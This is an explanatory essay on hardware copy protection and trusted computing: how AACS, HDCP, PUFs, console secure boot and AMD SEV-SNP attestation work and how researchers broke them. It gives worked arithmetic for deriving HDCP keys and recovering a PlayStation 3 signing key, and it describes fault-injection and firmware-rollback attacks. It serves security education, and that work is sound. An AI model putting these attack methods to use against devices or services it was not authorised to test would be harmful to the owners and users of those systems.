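Disney, IBM, Intel, Sony and four other companies founded the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) in 2004 to protect HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. AACS used the subset difference method. Each player had its own device keys, which it used to obtain the title key for the film on the disc. If a player's keys leaked, the industry could make new discs that the player could not open.

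*AACS*, a series of posts by Princeton University's technology policy centre, CITP, followed the first attacks in January 2007. An attacker who extracted device keys could keep them secret and run a website that accepted any disc's header and returned its title key. The AACS authority could trace him by sending the site fake headers that only half of all players could open, halving the number of suspects each time, as with pay-TV watermarks. But the attacker could make this much harder by choosing who could use the site.

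Sometimes the authority might do better to leave a known pirate alone. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) points out that once it revokes his keys, he has no reason to keep them secret and can publish them, opening every older disc. Suppose there are 500 films on disc, and the pirate has released title keys for 50 and adds three a week. If all the films are equally valuable, revocation saves 156 films over the next year but exposes the remaining 450. An attacker can therefore release title keys just slowly enough to avoid revocation. One reader of the blog replied that studios earn most of their money from a film in its first few weeks, which would make revocation more attractive.

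In April 2007, the authority revoked the keys of two PC disc-playing programs, PowerDVD and WinDVD. Their users had to install an update before they could watch new films. The next key was public before the new discs went on sale, according to an Ars Technica report forwarded in *Latest AACS revision defeated a week before release* (Farber, 2007).

The industry changed its keys every 90 days and attackers promptly extracted the new ones, a cycle that Freedom to Tinker, the Princeton centre's blog, called a treadmill. After four generations of discs, the popular copying tools could still decrypt them all. Slysoft, a company in Antigua, had begun selling such software, partly to people whose equipment would not play discs they had bought.

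The attackers took keys from software players, which must hold the keys in the computer's memory to use them. There is no sign that they broke the mathematics of the tree. This was a problem with software players in general more than with one careless maker. Revoking keys every 90 days could not keep up, because attackers could extract the new keys from updated players in the same way. Even if each extraction had taken ten days, the attackers could then have opened every disc made with those keys, including the ones from the first ten days.

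### HDCP gave away its master secret

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. Each device has its own private key, but all the private keys come from one master secret, and the mathematical method used to derive them was flawed.

Each device has 40 secret numbers and a public rule that selects 20 of them. When two devices connect, they exchange rules. Each adds up the numbers in its own list that the other's rule selects. The authority that issues the lists has chosen the numbers so that both devices get the same total, which becomes their shared key. Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (2006) gives an example with four numbers each:

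| Device | Secret numbers | Public rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 26, 19, 12, 7 | add numbers 1 and 2 |
| Bob | 13, 13, 22, 5 | add numbers 2 and 4 |
| Charlie | 22, 16, 5, 19 | add numbers 1 and 3 |
| Diane | 10, 21, 11, 14 | add numbers 2 and 3 |

Alice uses Bob's rule and gets 19 + 7 = 26. Bob uses Alice's rule and gets 13 + 13 = 26. An eavesdropper can see both rules but knows neither list.

Now suppose someone has extracted these four lists and wants the secret numbers of a fifth device, Ed, whose rule is to add numbers 1 and 4. If Alice connected to Ed, she would get 26 + 7 = 33, so Ed's first two numbers must also add up to 33. The other three lists give similar equations:

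- x₁ + x₂ = 33
- x₂ + x₄ = 18
- x₁ + x₃ = 41
- x₂ + x₃ = 24

The only solution is 25, 8, 16 and 10. The attacker has found Ed's whole list without touching Ed, and could also make up a working list for a device that does not exist.

In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that about 40 private keys would reveal the real master secret in the same way, after a few seconds of calculation. Some sets of 40 contain overlapping information, so in their simulations 40 random keys were enough about 30% of the time, and 50 were enough 99.9% of the time.

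HDCP had a revocation list, but anyone with the master secret could create new keys that were not on it. If players and screens used the same master secret, no revocation list could stop a pirate device that repeated the other device's public rule back to it and calculated the matching private key.

An attacker might not need to open 40 devices, because a single manufacturer could buy 10,000 keys, 250 times as many as the attack required, for $16,000. Crosby and colleagues trace the mistake to a demand for very cheap hardware. The designers had to fit HDCP into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic circuits of a chip, so they invented their own method. Crosby and colleagues thought conventional cryptography would fit into fewer than 30,000.

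The industry went ahead anyway. In September 2010, someone posted the master key online. Two days after the first reports, Intel confirmed that the key was genuine and was still investigating how anyone had obtained it, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. The leak fitted the 2001 prediction, but it does not prove that someone used the 40-key method, because the key could also have been stolen directly.

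The leak probably did less for piracy than DeCSS had. Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010) reports the view that using the key would require special hardware, whereas CSS could run in software. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* called HDCP "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market" and expected little change for consumers, because mainstream manufacturers would probably keep buying licences.

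Later versions of HDCP also had problems. In 2012, the company that licenses it moved from version 2.1 to 2.2 after a researcher reported flaws, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012).

### Films that no longer need a key

A pirate can avoid the tracing method described above by publishing the film itself. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu explain in *Tracing and Revoking Pirate Rebroadcasts* that tracing that depends on testing a pirate decoder does not work if there is no decoder to test. At the time, AACS was the only system they knew of that could both trace such a leak and revoke the keys behind it.

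AACS did this by putting slightly different versions of a film on the same disc. In the example that Jin and Lotspiech give, the film has 15 short scenes with 16 variations each, and a player's keys open only one variation of each scene. If each scene lasts two seconds, the extra video adds up to seven and a half minutes. The studios use 256 of the possible combinations, chosen so that any two differ in at least 14 of the 15 scenes. One pirated film narrows the search to the players that received that version, and a series of films can identify one player among more than 4 billion. (The section on licensed model weights returns to marked copies.)

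Many players share each of the keys for these versions, so revoking a key can also affect honest players. The risk follows Kuhn's formula. AACS gave each manufacturer its own section of the key table to limit the damage. But if the authority revoked 32 players from one manufacturer, half of the keys in that section could be compromised. The manufacturer's honest players might then have to try their keys from 18 columns of the table to find one that still worked. Using more than about four columns made tracing harder, because the authority had to divide the versions among the columns. Jin and Lotspiech therefore recommended a larger table, which would reduce the 18 columns to six.

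Even perfect tracing and immediate revocation would protect only future discs. A revoked player can still decrypt every disc it could decrypt before, and anyone who has downloaded a decrypted film can still watch and copy it without a key.

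## From 2002: keys from manufacturing variation, and locked game consoles

Revocation depends on each device having its own key. But a chip factory copies one circuit millions of times, so it needs an extra step to make every chip different.

Most makers store the key in fuses, tiny conductors that a strong current breaks permanently. Each fuse holds one bit, whose value depends on whether the fuse is broken, so 256 fuses can hold a 256-bit key. During chip testing, factory equipment fetches a random key from a protected server and breaks the fuses needed to encode it. The equipment then breaks another fuse to block outside access to the key.

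If the key is symmetric, somebody also has to keep a list of the keys and send it to the company that will check the devices. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe British and American intelligence agencies intercepting SIM keys that card makers sent to phone networks. The card maker Gemalto acknowledged in 2015 that its office network had probably been attacked, but denied a mass theft of keys.

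A chip can avoid the list by generating its own private key, breaking its own fuses and releasing only the public key, which the maker then certifies. This requires a good method of generating keys. In 2017, researchers found that many Infineon chips chose the primes for RSA keys so predictably that an outsider could work out the private key from the public one. Estonia therefore had to replace the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards.

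It also relies on an honest factory. An employee who can't copy a chip's private key may still be able to generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and have the factory certify it as a chip. The maker can check for this by comparing the number of certificates with the number of chips.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) replaces the stored number with random variation between chips that the factory cannot control. The table shows who could copy the key under each arrangement.

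| Stage | Factory writes the key | Chip generates the key | Chip derives the key from a PUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | A designer who adds a hidden way to read it | The same designer, or one who weakens the random number generator | A designer who adds a hidden way to read it |
| Chip testing | Anyone who controls the key server or programming equipment | Someone who alters the test program or uses a test connection before the factory locks it | The same people, and anyone whose job is to record the PUF's output |
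| Delivery of key lists | Anyone who steals a list | Nobody, as there is no list of private keys | Anyone who steals recorded outputs, if the system uses them |
| Assembly and ownership | Someone who attacks the chip | Someone who attacks the chip | Someone who attacks the chip, usually while it has power |

### Glass beads, racing signals and memory cells

In 2002, a group at the MIT Media Lab mixed glass beads into clear epoxy to make tokens one centimetre square, each containing about a cent's worth of material. A laser shining through a token produces a speckled pattern that depends on the position of every bead, and a camera and software reduce this pattern to 2,400 bits. Turning the token by a tenth of a degree produces an unrelated pattern. The group estimated that one token could produce about 24 billion different patterns, depending on the position and angle of the beam.

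A bank could record some of these answers before issuing the token and later ask for each one only once. On average, patterns from unrelated tokens differed in half of their bits, and two readings of the same token differed in a quarter, so the group accepted a token if no more than 41% of the bits had changed. Drilling a hole half a millimetre wide changed 46% of the bits, so the token was tamper-evident as well as hard to copy.

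Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Silicon Physical Random Functions*, applied the idea to ordinary chips. They put an identical circuit into several programmable chips and measured how fast a signal travelled round a loop. The speed differed by 0.5% to 3% between chips, but by only about 0.003% between repeated measurements of the same loop. Warming a chip from 25 to 50 °C changed the speed by 5%, which would have masked the differences between chips, but the ratio of the speeds of two loops on the same chip changed by only 0.01%.

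Taking 1% as the signal and 0.01% as the noise gives a ratio of 100. By the formula that Gassend and colleagues used, one measurement then yields up to:

**½ × log₂(1 + 100) ≈ 3.3 bits**

Ten measurements yield 33 bits, enough to tell about 10 billion chips apart.

They called such a design "manufacturer resistant" because even its maker could not produce two identical chips. This reduces the need to trust the factory but does not remove it, because someone still has to record the genuine chip's responses before the chip is sold.

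Most commercial PUFs use SRAM, a type of memory found in nearly every digital chip. An SRAM cell contains two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, each feeding the other. When the power comes on, small differences between their transistors make the cell settle at 0 or 1. Most cells settle at the same value every time, so the start-up pattern can serve as a key. This requires no extra circuit, and the pattern does not exist while the power is off.

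Researchers call an SRAM PUF "weak" because it has only one or a few patterns, while a "strong" PUF can answer a huge number of challenges. The terms do not describe how hard each is to break.

### From a noisy pattern to a stable key

Some memory cells do not always start in the same state, and a key with one wrong bit is useless. The chip therefore stores helper data, extra bits that correct the errors without revealing the key.

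In this example, the factory repeats each bit of a three-bit key three times and combines the result with the start-up pattern using XOR, which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. The output, called helper data, does not have to be secret. The chip later XORs it with a new start-up pattern, in which two cells have changed (in bold), and takes a majority vote in each group of three.

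| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Key bit, repeated | 111 | 000 | 111 |
| Start-up pattern at the factory | 101 | 100 | 011 |
| Helper data | 010 | 100 | 100 |
| Later start-up pattern | 1**1**1 | 100 | 01**0** |
| Later pattern XOR helper data | 101 | 000 | 110 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who reads the helper data 010 learns that the first group started as either 101 or 010, but not which. If the start-up bits are random, each group of three memory cells still provides one secret bit.

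Repeating each bit three times is not enough in practice. If 15% of cells start with the wrong value, about 6% of the majority votes fail, and a 128-bit key would be recovered correctly only about once in 3,000 attempts. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) cites a better scheme that tolerates the same error rate and fails at most once in a billion attempts, using 1,024 memory cells and 896 bits of helper data for a 128-bit key. The helper data is public, and subtracting its 896 bits from the 1,024 random ones leaves 128 that an attacker does not know.

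### A copy made of software

Gassend and colleagues thought the most plausible attack on a strong PUF was to collect many of its responses and build a model that predicted the rest. Their early experiments suggested that this would be hard. Eight years later, one of them, Srinivas Devadas, co-wrote a paper showing that such models could predict the responses of several leading designs.

The simplest design they attacked was the arbiter PUF, in which two signals race along parallel paths through a series of stages. Each bit of the challenge decides whether the signals swap paths at one stage, and the answer is 0 or 1 depending on which signal wins. There are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges for a 64-stage PUF, far too many to record. But the difference between the finishing times is simply a sum of small delays:

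**Δ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + w₆₄Φ₆₄ + w₆₅**

The weights w depend on the chip's delays, and each Φ is +1 or −1, depending on the challenge. The sign of Δ gives the answer. An attacker therefore needs to estimate only 65 numbers, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds them quickly.

Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, reported these results for 64 stages, using one core of a computer worth less than €1,000. The XOR versions run several arbiter PUFs on the same challenge and combine their answers, so the attacker never sees any single PUF's answer.

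| Design | Answers collected | Correct predictions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arbiter PUF | 640 | 95% | 0.01 seconds |
| One arbiter PUF | 2,555 | 99% | 0.13 seconds |
| One arbiter PUF | 18,050 | 99.9% | 0.6 seconds |
| Four, combined by XOR | 12,000 | 99% | under 4 minutes |
| Five, combined by XOR | 80,000 | 99% | about 2 hours |
| Six, combined by XOR | 200,000 | 99% | 31 hours |

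A real 64-stage arbiter PUF gives the same answer to only about 95% of inputs when the temperature changes by 45 °C. A model that predicts 99% of the chip's answers correctly can therefore reproduce them more consistently than the chip does after such a change.

The attack works on only one chip at a time because each chip needs its own model, but repeating it takes almost no effort. PUFs of this kind can answer millions of challenges a second, so an attacker with access to the chip could collect 2,555 answers in about a thousandth of a second.

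Adding arbiters makes the PUF harder to predict but less reliable. If each of six arbiters is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, their combined answer is wrong about 23% of the time. Rührmair and colleagues thought adding stages was better, because it slowed the attack without making the answers much less stable.

Their data came from simulations. They added errors to imitate real chips and found that the attack on XOR designs still worked when given three or four times as many answers. A follow-up, *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, also applied the attacks to measurements from real chips.

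A designer can block this attack by hashing the PUF's answers inside the chip before sending them out. An attacker then has to probe the internal wiring to see the original answers. SRAM PUFs are not vulnerable to this attack because they have no large set of answers to predict, but an attacker can read their one pattern directly.

### The clone of an unclonable chip

By 2013, NXP and Microsemi had both announced products with SRAM PUFs. That year, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues reported what they believed was the first physical clone of any PUF in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*. They altered a second chip with a focused ion beam until its memory started up in exactly the same pattern as the original's. Slides for *Invasive PUF Analysis* (Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues, 2013) show that they did this by trimming individual transistors, and that the memory still worked normally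 afterwards.

The researchers attacked their own proof-of-concept design, not a commercial security chip. A criminal would rarely need to make a physical clone, because anyone who has read the key can usually put it in ordinary memory and write a program that behaves like the chip. The clone mattered mainly because it showed that a "physically unclonable function" could be physically cloned.

Reading the pattern is the more practical threat. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, a later review by the same Berlin group (Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues), includes a laser image taken through the chip showing the contents of a microcontroller's SRAM. The microcontroller was an MSP430 with 180-nanometre features, which are large by current standards. An attacker can also thin a chip by up to 99% to reach the memory cells without changing their start-up pattern.

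The need for a stable key undermines the claim that a PUF makes a chip tamper-evident. The Media Lab's epoxy tokens changed when someone drilled into them, but manufacturers want an SRAM PUF to give the same key in heat and cold and as the chip ages. The more disturbances the PUF tolerates, the less likely its key is to change when an attacker tampers with the chip.

Some attacks do not require opening the chip. Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann (2013) cloned SRAM PUFs in two custom 65-nanometre chips by exploiting the fact that memory briefly keeps its contents after losing power. *Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) judged SRAM PUFs only marginally more secure than ordinary key storage.

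More recent work shows why companies still use PUFs, though it does not overturn that judgement. *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025) describes SRAM PUFs as the most common type available to the public. Pevtsov, Demenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Physically unclonable functions in digital integrated circuits*, call the technology mature and effective when combined with error correction. Their assessment covers reliability as well as attacks, so it can hold even if a well-equipped laboratory can read the key.

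Much of the work in 2026 concerns reliability. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) reviews how voltage, temperature and ageing change the start-up bits, and considers PUFs as a way to detect altered or substituted AI models on small devices. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) describes a quick factory test that finds stable cells by writing 1 to every cell, cutting the power briefly and keeping the cells that have changed to 0.

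It also points out that a running chip cannot read its start-up pattern again, because other data has replaced it. If the chip needs the key later, it has to keep a copy somewhere, which gives an attacker a second place to look.

### Secure boot and the owner of a console

A game console poses most of the problems covered so far. Its maker wants it to run only approved games, but its owner can keep it at home for years and take it apart. At a 2019 conference, Tony Chen of Microsoft compared securing a console to building a nuclear shelter in hostile territory that anyone with the right key can enter easily, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019).

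Consoles rely on secure boot, a series of checks that begins when the power comes on:

1. The processor runs a short program in the boot ROM, which is part of the silicon.
2. This program checks the signature on the next program, using a public key in the ROM or fuses, and runs it only if the signature is valid.
3. That program checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system and the games.

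The maker can update later programs, but not the ROM in a console it has already sold. Old versions of these programs with known flaws still have valid signatures, so the maker also uses fuses to block them. A new version can break a fuse, and the console then refuses to run older versions because the number of broken fuses shows that they are out of date.

The first Xbox, released in 2001, kept its secret boot code inside a chip and a decoy in a separate memory. But the secret code travelled unencrypted to the processor over a fast connection, and simple custom hardware could record it on the way. The designers had relied on the connection being too fast to tap.

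Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, criticise researchers who cite modchips, small circuits added to consoles, as a reason to develop better circuit-board inspection. They say these researchers rarely discuss the design and programming mistakes that made the attacks possible.

### PlayStation 3: the same random number every time

Sony's PlayStation 3, released in 2006, checked programs using ECDSA signatures, the method used by the YubiKeys described earlier. Each signature needs a new secret number k, but Sony used the same one repeatedly.

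Suppose Sony signs two programs whose hashes are h₁ and h₂. The value r depends on k, so it is also the same in both signatures:

**s₁ = (h₁ + r·d) / k**

**s₂ = (h₂ + r·d) / k**

Subtracting one from the other removes the private key d, leaving only k unknown:

**k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)**

As with the YubiKeys, k then gives away the private key, d = (s₁·k − h₁) / r.

For example, suppose d = 7, k = 5 and r = 3, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11. If the hashes are 4 and 9, the signatures are s₁ = 5 and s₂ = 6. An outsider calculates k = (4 − 9) / (5 − 6) = 5, and then d = (5 × 5 − 4) / 3 = 7. The numbers used in practice are much longer, but the calculation is just as easy.

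The hacker group fail0verflow presented the mistake at a conference in Berlin in December 2010. Hackers first had to gain enough access to a console to decrypt the signatures, but then they needed only two of them to sign programs that the console accepted as Sony's.

The private key was meant to stay with Sony and was never in any console, so tamper resistance would not have protected it. Sony exposed it through its own signatures. Sony changed its keys in later updates, but it still had to accept games already on disc, which were signed with the old keys.

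The group also had a motive other than piracy. Earlier that year, Sony had removed a feature that let owners install Linux.

### Xbox 360: a pulse that did not reset the processor

Microsoft gave each Xbox 360 its own key in the processor's fuses and used other fuses to block old system software. When hackers found a flaw in one version, Microsoft could fix it and stop updated consoles from going back to that version.

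In 2011, two hackers known as GliGli and Tiros published an attack on the check itself. One of the console's early boot programs calculates a hash of the next program and compares it with the correct value. GliGli and Tiros slowed the processor down and sent a pulse too short to restart it along its reset wire. If the timing was right, the pulse disturbed the comparison, and the processor treated an altered program as genuine.

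This attack was a form of fault injection. It often failed, so a small added chip restarted the console and retried until it worked. The break was per-unit, since every console needed its own chip and some soldering, but it was cheap enough to repeat that a trade in modified consoles developed. Correct signatures and well-kept keys did not help, because the processor skipped over the result of the signature check.

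### Nintendo Switch: a mistake in permanent code

The Nintendo Switch, released in 2017, used Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip. The chip's boot ROM includes a recovery mode that lets factories and repairers load software over a USB cable. The software must have a valid signature, but a mistake in the USB code let an attacker take control before the chip checked the signature.

A USB request specifies how much data should be returned, and the ROM did not properly check this length before copying data into a small area of memory. A request for too much data made the ROM overwrite neighbouring memory, including the address of the next instruction the processor would run. This let an attacker run their own program on the processor.

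Katherine Temkin and the ReSwitched group disclosed the flaw in April 2018, and fail0verflow published its own version at about the same time. Nvidia had included fuses for small corrections to the ROM, but only the factory could use them, so Nintendo could fix new consoles, but no update could fix those already sold. The flaw also affected other products with the same chip.

This was a class break that took almost no work or money to repeat on another console, since it needed no glitch and no added chip. Nintendo could still ban individual consoles that ran pirated games from its online services, because each console had its own certificate for them. Unlike BSkyB's deactivation messages, the ban took effect on Nintendo's servers, where the owner could not block it.

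### The Xbox One's twelve years

Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, claimed that hackers had modified every earlier console to allow piracy, but that the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had resisted this for almost six years. He overstated the PlayStation 4's security, because by 2018 hackers had published ways to run pirated games on PlayStation 4s with older software. His claim about the Xbox One proved much more accurate.

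The Xbox One, released in 2013, was designed both to resist attacks and to recover from successful ones. Its operating system, hypervisor (the program that keeps different systems apart) and firmware each have separate protection. According to the abstract of Markus Gaasedelen's RE//verse talk, *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the keys for these layers change between versions. Breaking one version therefore does not let an attacker decrypt or run later updates and games. Kuhn had recommended easily changed keys for the same reason.

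The exception is the boot ROM of the console's security processor, which Microsoft could not replace. Microsoft kept it very small, which left fewer places for a mistake like the one in the Switch.

Microsoft also gave hobbyists less reason to attack the console. From 2016, anyone could pay a small fee to put an ordinary Xbox One into developer mode and run their own programs on it. Many Xbox One games also came out on PC, where they were easier to pirate.

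The console's security had also partly failed before 2026. In 2024, a hacker published an exploit that gave control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, in the part of the console that runs apps. Games run in a separate part, so the exploit did not enable piracy, and Microsoft could fix it with an update.

In 2026, Gaasedelen presented a much deeper break, called Bliss, which TechSpot describes as the first public, reproducible breach of the Xbox One's hardware defences. The Xbox 360's reset attack was not possible on this console, so he briefly lowered the processor's supply voltage. According to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), one such glitch made the processor skip the loop that sets up memory protection. Another, while it was copying data, made it jump to instructions he had supplied.

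He could not see what the processor was doing, so he had to work out the timing from its power use and other outside signals. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* gives a range of about 100,000 to several million restarts for the search.

No update can correct the flaw, but it affects only the original model of the Xbox One. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes the attack as impractical for widespread use and likely to be more useful for studying and preserving the console's software. Someone could make the attack easier to repeat, as happened with modchips for the Xbox 360, but there is much less money in it now. Microsoft had stopped making the Xbox One by the end of 2020, more than five years before Gaasedelen's talk.

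## From 2015: processors that sign statements about themselves

Secure boot stops a console from running unapproved software, but it does not prove to anyone else what the console is running. In 2015, Intel began selling processors that could sign statements about the software they were running. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program keep part of its code and data in an enclave, a region of memory that even the operating system could not read. The processor could then prove to someone at another computer which code the enclave contained.

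Newer TEEs protect a whole virtual machine, a software version of a computer that shares a server with others. Intel's design is called TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), and AMD's is called SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). Both are mainly for cloud computing, where a customer's virtual machine runs on somebody else's server. Normally, anyone who controls the server's hypervisor, such as an employee of the cloud operator or a hacker, can read everything in the virtual machines it manages.

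### What the processor isolates and encrypts

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD keeps the hypervisor out of virtual machines' memory. A small security processor on the same chip generates a random key for each virtual machine, and the hypervisor cannot obtain these keys. The memory controller uses the machine's key to encrypt data going to the memory chips and decrypt it coming back. Data inside the processor stays unencrypted for speed.

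AMD reached this design in four stages. The first used one key for all memory, which protected against a stolen memory module but not against software on the server. The second gave each virtual machine its own key, but left the values the processor was working on readable whenever the virtual machine paused. The third encrypted those values as well.

A malicious hypervisor could still tamper with data it could not read. Suppose a virtual machine counts wrong password attempts. The hypervisor could copy the encrypted memory page while the count was zero, then put the copy back after every few guesses. SEV-SNP, the fourth stage, prevents this with a table that records which virtual machine owns each page and its address in that machine. The processor stops the hypervisor from writing to those pages. If the hypervisor substitutes a different page, the virtual machine receives a warning the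 next time it uses that address.

The hypervisor can still shut down the virtual machine or get some information from its timing. SEV-SNP also does not protect against mistakes in the customer's own software.

Nvidia extended this kind of protection to AI accelerators with the H100, which the blog Unmitigated Risk lists as shipping in confidential form in 2023. The accelerator does not work alone, because a virtual machine protected by the server's main processor has to control it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the arrangement with TDX and Nvidia's newer B200. The virtual machine and the accelerator encrypt the data and commands that pass between them, and the accelerators encrypt their links to one another. (The section on licensed model weights covers the cost in speed.)

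Nvidia gives each accelerator its own key and certifies that key, so the accelerator can sign a report about itself. A customer checks this report together with one from the main processor.

### Checking an attestation before releasing a key

Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on a rented AMD server. It has uploaded the records in encrypted form and will release the key only to its own program, running in a protected virtual machine. The exchange could go like this:

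1. The hospital sends the virtual machine a fresh random number.
2. The program in the virtual machine generates a new key pair for this conversation. It hashes the public key together with the hospital's number and passes the result to the security processor.
3. The security processor puts that hash in a report of about a kilobyte. It adds a measurement of the software, the firmware versions, the chip's identity number and the virtual machine's settings, then signs the report with a key that only this chip should have.
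4. The hospital checks the signatures. AMD's root key signs a key for each family of processors, the family key signs a certificate for each chip's key, and the chip's key signs the report.
5. The hospital compares the measurement with one it has calculated from its own copy of the software, and checks the settings and firmware versions.
6. It repeats the hash in step 2, using its own number and the public key it has received. If the result matches, it encrypts the key to the records with that public key and sends it.

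Each check prevents a different fraud.

| What the hospital checks | What could happen without the check |
|---|---|
| Signatures back to AMD's root key | A program on an ordinary computer could pose as a protected virtual machine |
| Measurement | The operator could alter the software before starting it |
| Debugging switched off | The operator could use debugging commands to look inside |
| Firmware versions | The operator could use old firmware with a known flaw |
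| Random number | The operator could replay an old report |
| Hash of the public key | The operator could pass on a genuine report with his own public key |

The security processor makes the measurement by starting with one hash and updating it for every page of memory it loads. Each new hash depends on the previous one, the contents of the page and its address, so changing a single byte or loading the pages in another order produces a different result. The measurement covers only what the virtual machine contains when it starts. It identifies the software but doesn't establish that the software is safe, since a program with a hidden back door also has a valid measurement.

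Like any challenge–response test, the exchange cannot detect a stolen key.

### A different key for each firmware version

Cloud servers have the same problem with old firmware as consoles, because the operator can usually reinstall a signed version that has a known flaw. Console makers used fuses to block old versions, but AMD gave each firmware version a different signing key.

AMD's earlier SEV processors show why this was necessary. Each had one permanent attestation key and simply stated its firmware version in the report. Shen and Qin (2026) recount in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that an attacker could install old firmware, exploit it to extract the key, and then sign reports claiming any version.

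SEV-SNP derives its keys from a root seed, a secret number in the chip's fuses. A simplified example is a chip with five firmware versions, a root seed of 37, and a hash that squares a number and keeps the last two digits. The root seed belongs to the newest possible version, and hashing a version's seed produces the seed for the version before it.

| Firmware version | Seed | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
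| 5 | 37 | Root seed |
| 4 | 69 | 37² = 1369 |
| 3 | 61 | 69² = 4761 |
| 2 | 21 | 61² = 3721 |
| 1 | 41 | 21² = 441 |

When the chip starts with version 3, its boot ROM hashes the root seed twice, passes the result, 61, to the firmware and locks the root seed away. The firmware uses 61 to make its signing key. An attacker who takes over version 3 can easily calculate 21 and 41, but to sign as version 4 he needs a number whose square ends in 61. There are four of these (19, 31, 69 and 81), and he cannot tell from 61 which one is right. With two digits he could try them all. A real seed has 256 bits and AMD uses a cryptographic hash, so working backwards is impractical.

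The actual chain has room for versions 0 to 255, and the chip repeats the process for three layers of firmware. AMD designed the chain so that newer firmware can calculate older seeds. This lets the server keep signing with its old keys after an update until AMD issues certificates for the new ones. The hospital therefore has to set a minimum version and reject signatures from anything older.

This works well when a flaw affects only the firmware or microcode (the processor's own low-level instructions). In February 2025, for example, Google reported that attackers could load malicious microcode on AMD processors. AMD issued an update and let customers confirm from the attestation report that a server had installed it.

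### BadFuse and the root seed

The whole chain depends on the root seed. Shen and Qin used only software to recover it from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Earlier researchers had extracted the same secret by disturbing the processor's voltage, which required physical access to the server.

Their attack, BadFuse, requires full control of the server's software, including the ability to replace the firmware stored on its motherboard. A malicious cloud operator has this control, and SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from such an operator.

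Two faults made it possible. A flaw in how Milan decrypts firmware let Shen and Qin run their own code on the security processor, an attack they call MilanLaunchy. AMD had fixed this flaw in newer firmware, but the boot ROM does not stop an attacker from reinstalling the old version. Versioned keys should have made reinstalling it almost harmless, since old firmware should only have access to old seeds.

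The second fault was that AMD had stopped software from reading the secret fuses but not from writing to them. An attacker who can change a secret and observe how the chip's keys change may be able to work out the secret without reading it. AMD had designed error checks for these fuses that would have made this harder, but the chips Shen and Qin examined did not use them.

Someone with a chip's root seed can forge its reports for every firmware version, including versions AMD has not released yet. A firmware update cannot restore trust in the chip, because all its future keys come from the same seed.

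Each Milan chip has a different seed, so this is a per-unit break. However, the attack is done in software, so it is easy to repeat, and one chip may be enough anyway. The hospital in the example accepts a report from any chip that AMD has certified, so an attacker with one stolen seed could run the hospital's program on an ordinary computer and sign a false report that it was running in a protected virtual machine.

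Shen and Qin tested EPYC 7413 processors and claim the result only for that generation, Milan, not for later ones. A cautious customer could therefore refuse reports from all Milan servers, though this would also exclude servers whose reports are genuine.

They reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026 and BadFuse on 8 April. Three weeks later, AMD replied that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" on BadFuse, because it depended on MilanLaunchy, which used a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls MilanLaunchy a "legacy attack" that firmware from 2021 had already prevented.

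AMD is right that BadFuse needs the older flaw, but an attacker who controls the server can reinstall the old firmware that has it. Customers were relying on the versioned keys to detect such a rollback, and BadFuse lets the attacker forge the evidence they would check.

### Reading the wires to the memory

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on the connection between a processor and its memory chips. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket.

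The attacks were possible because of how server processors encrypt memory. If a processor writes the same data to the same address twice with the same key, the encrypted result is the same. For example, if an address always contains either YES or NO, and YES becomes 8F2C when encrypted, anyone who learns this once can recognise every later YES at that address without breaking the cipher. The processors also don't reliably check that the memory has returned the latest data rather than an old copy.

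Server processors adopted only one of the two remedies for the weakness in the Dallas chip, encrypting larger blocks, of 16 bytes. They omit the other, a full check for changes, because it takes up memory and slows the processor. The original SGX for personal computers had this check and also encrypted the same data differently each time, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel dropped both features so that its servers could protect up to a terabyte.

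SEV-SNP's table of pages does not solve the problem, because it controls what software can do through the processor, and a circuit board on the memory connection bypasses the processor.

In the WireTap attack, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University recorded encrypted data on its way to and from an Intel server's memory and extracted the key the server uses to sign SGX attestations. Their equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

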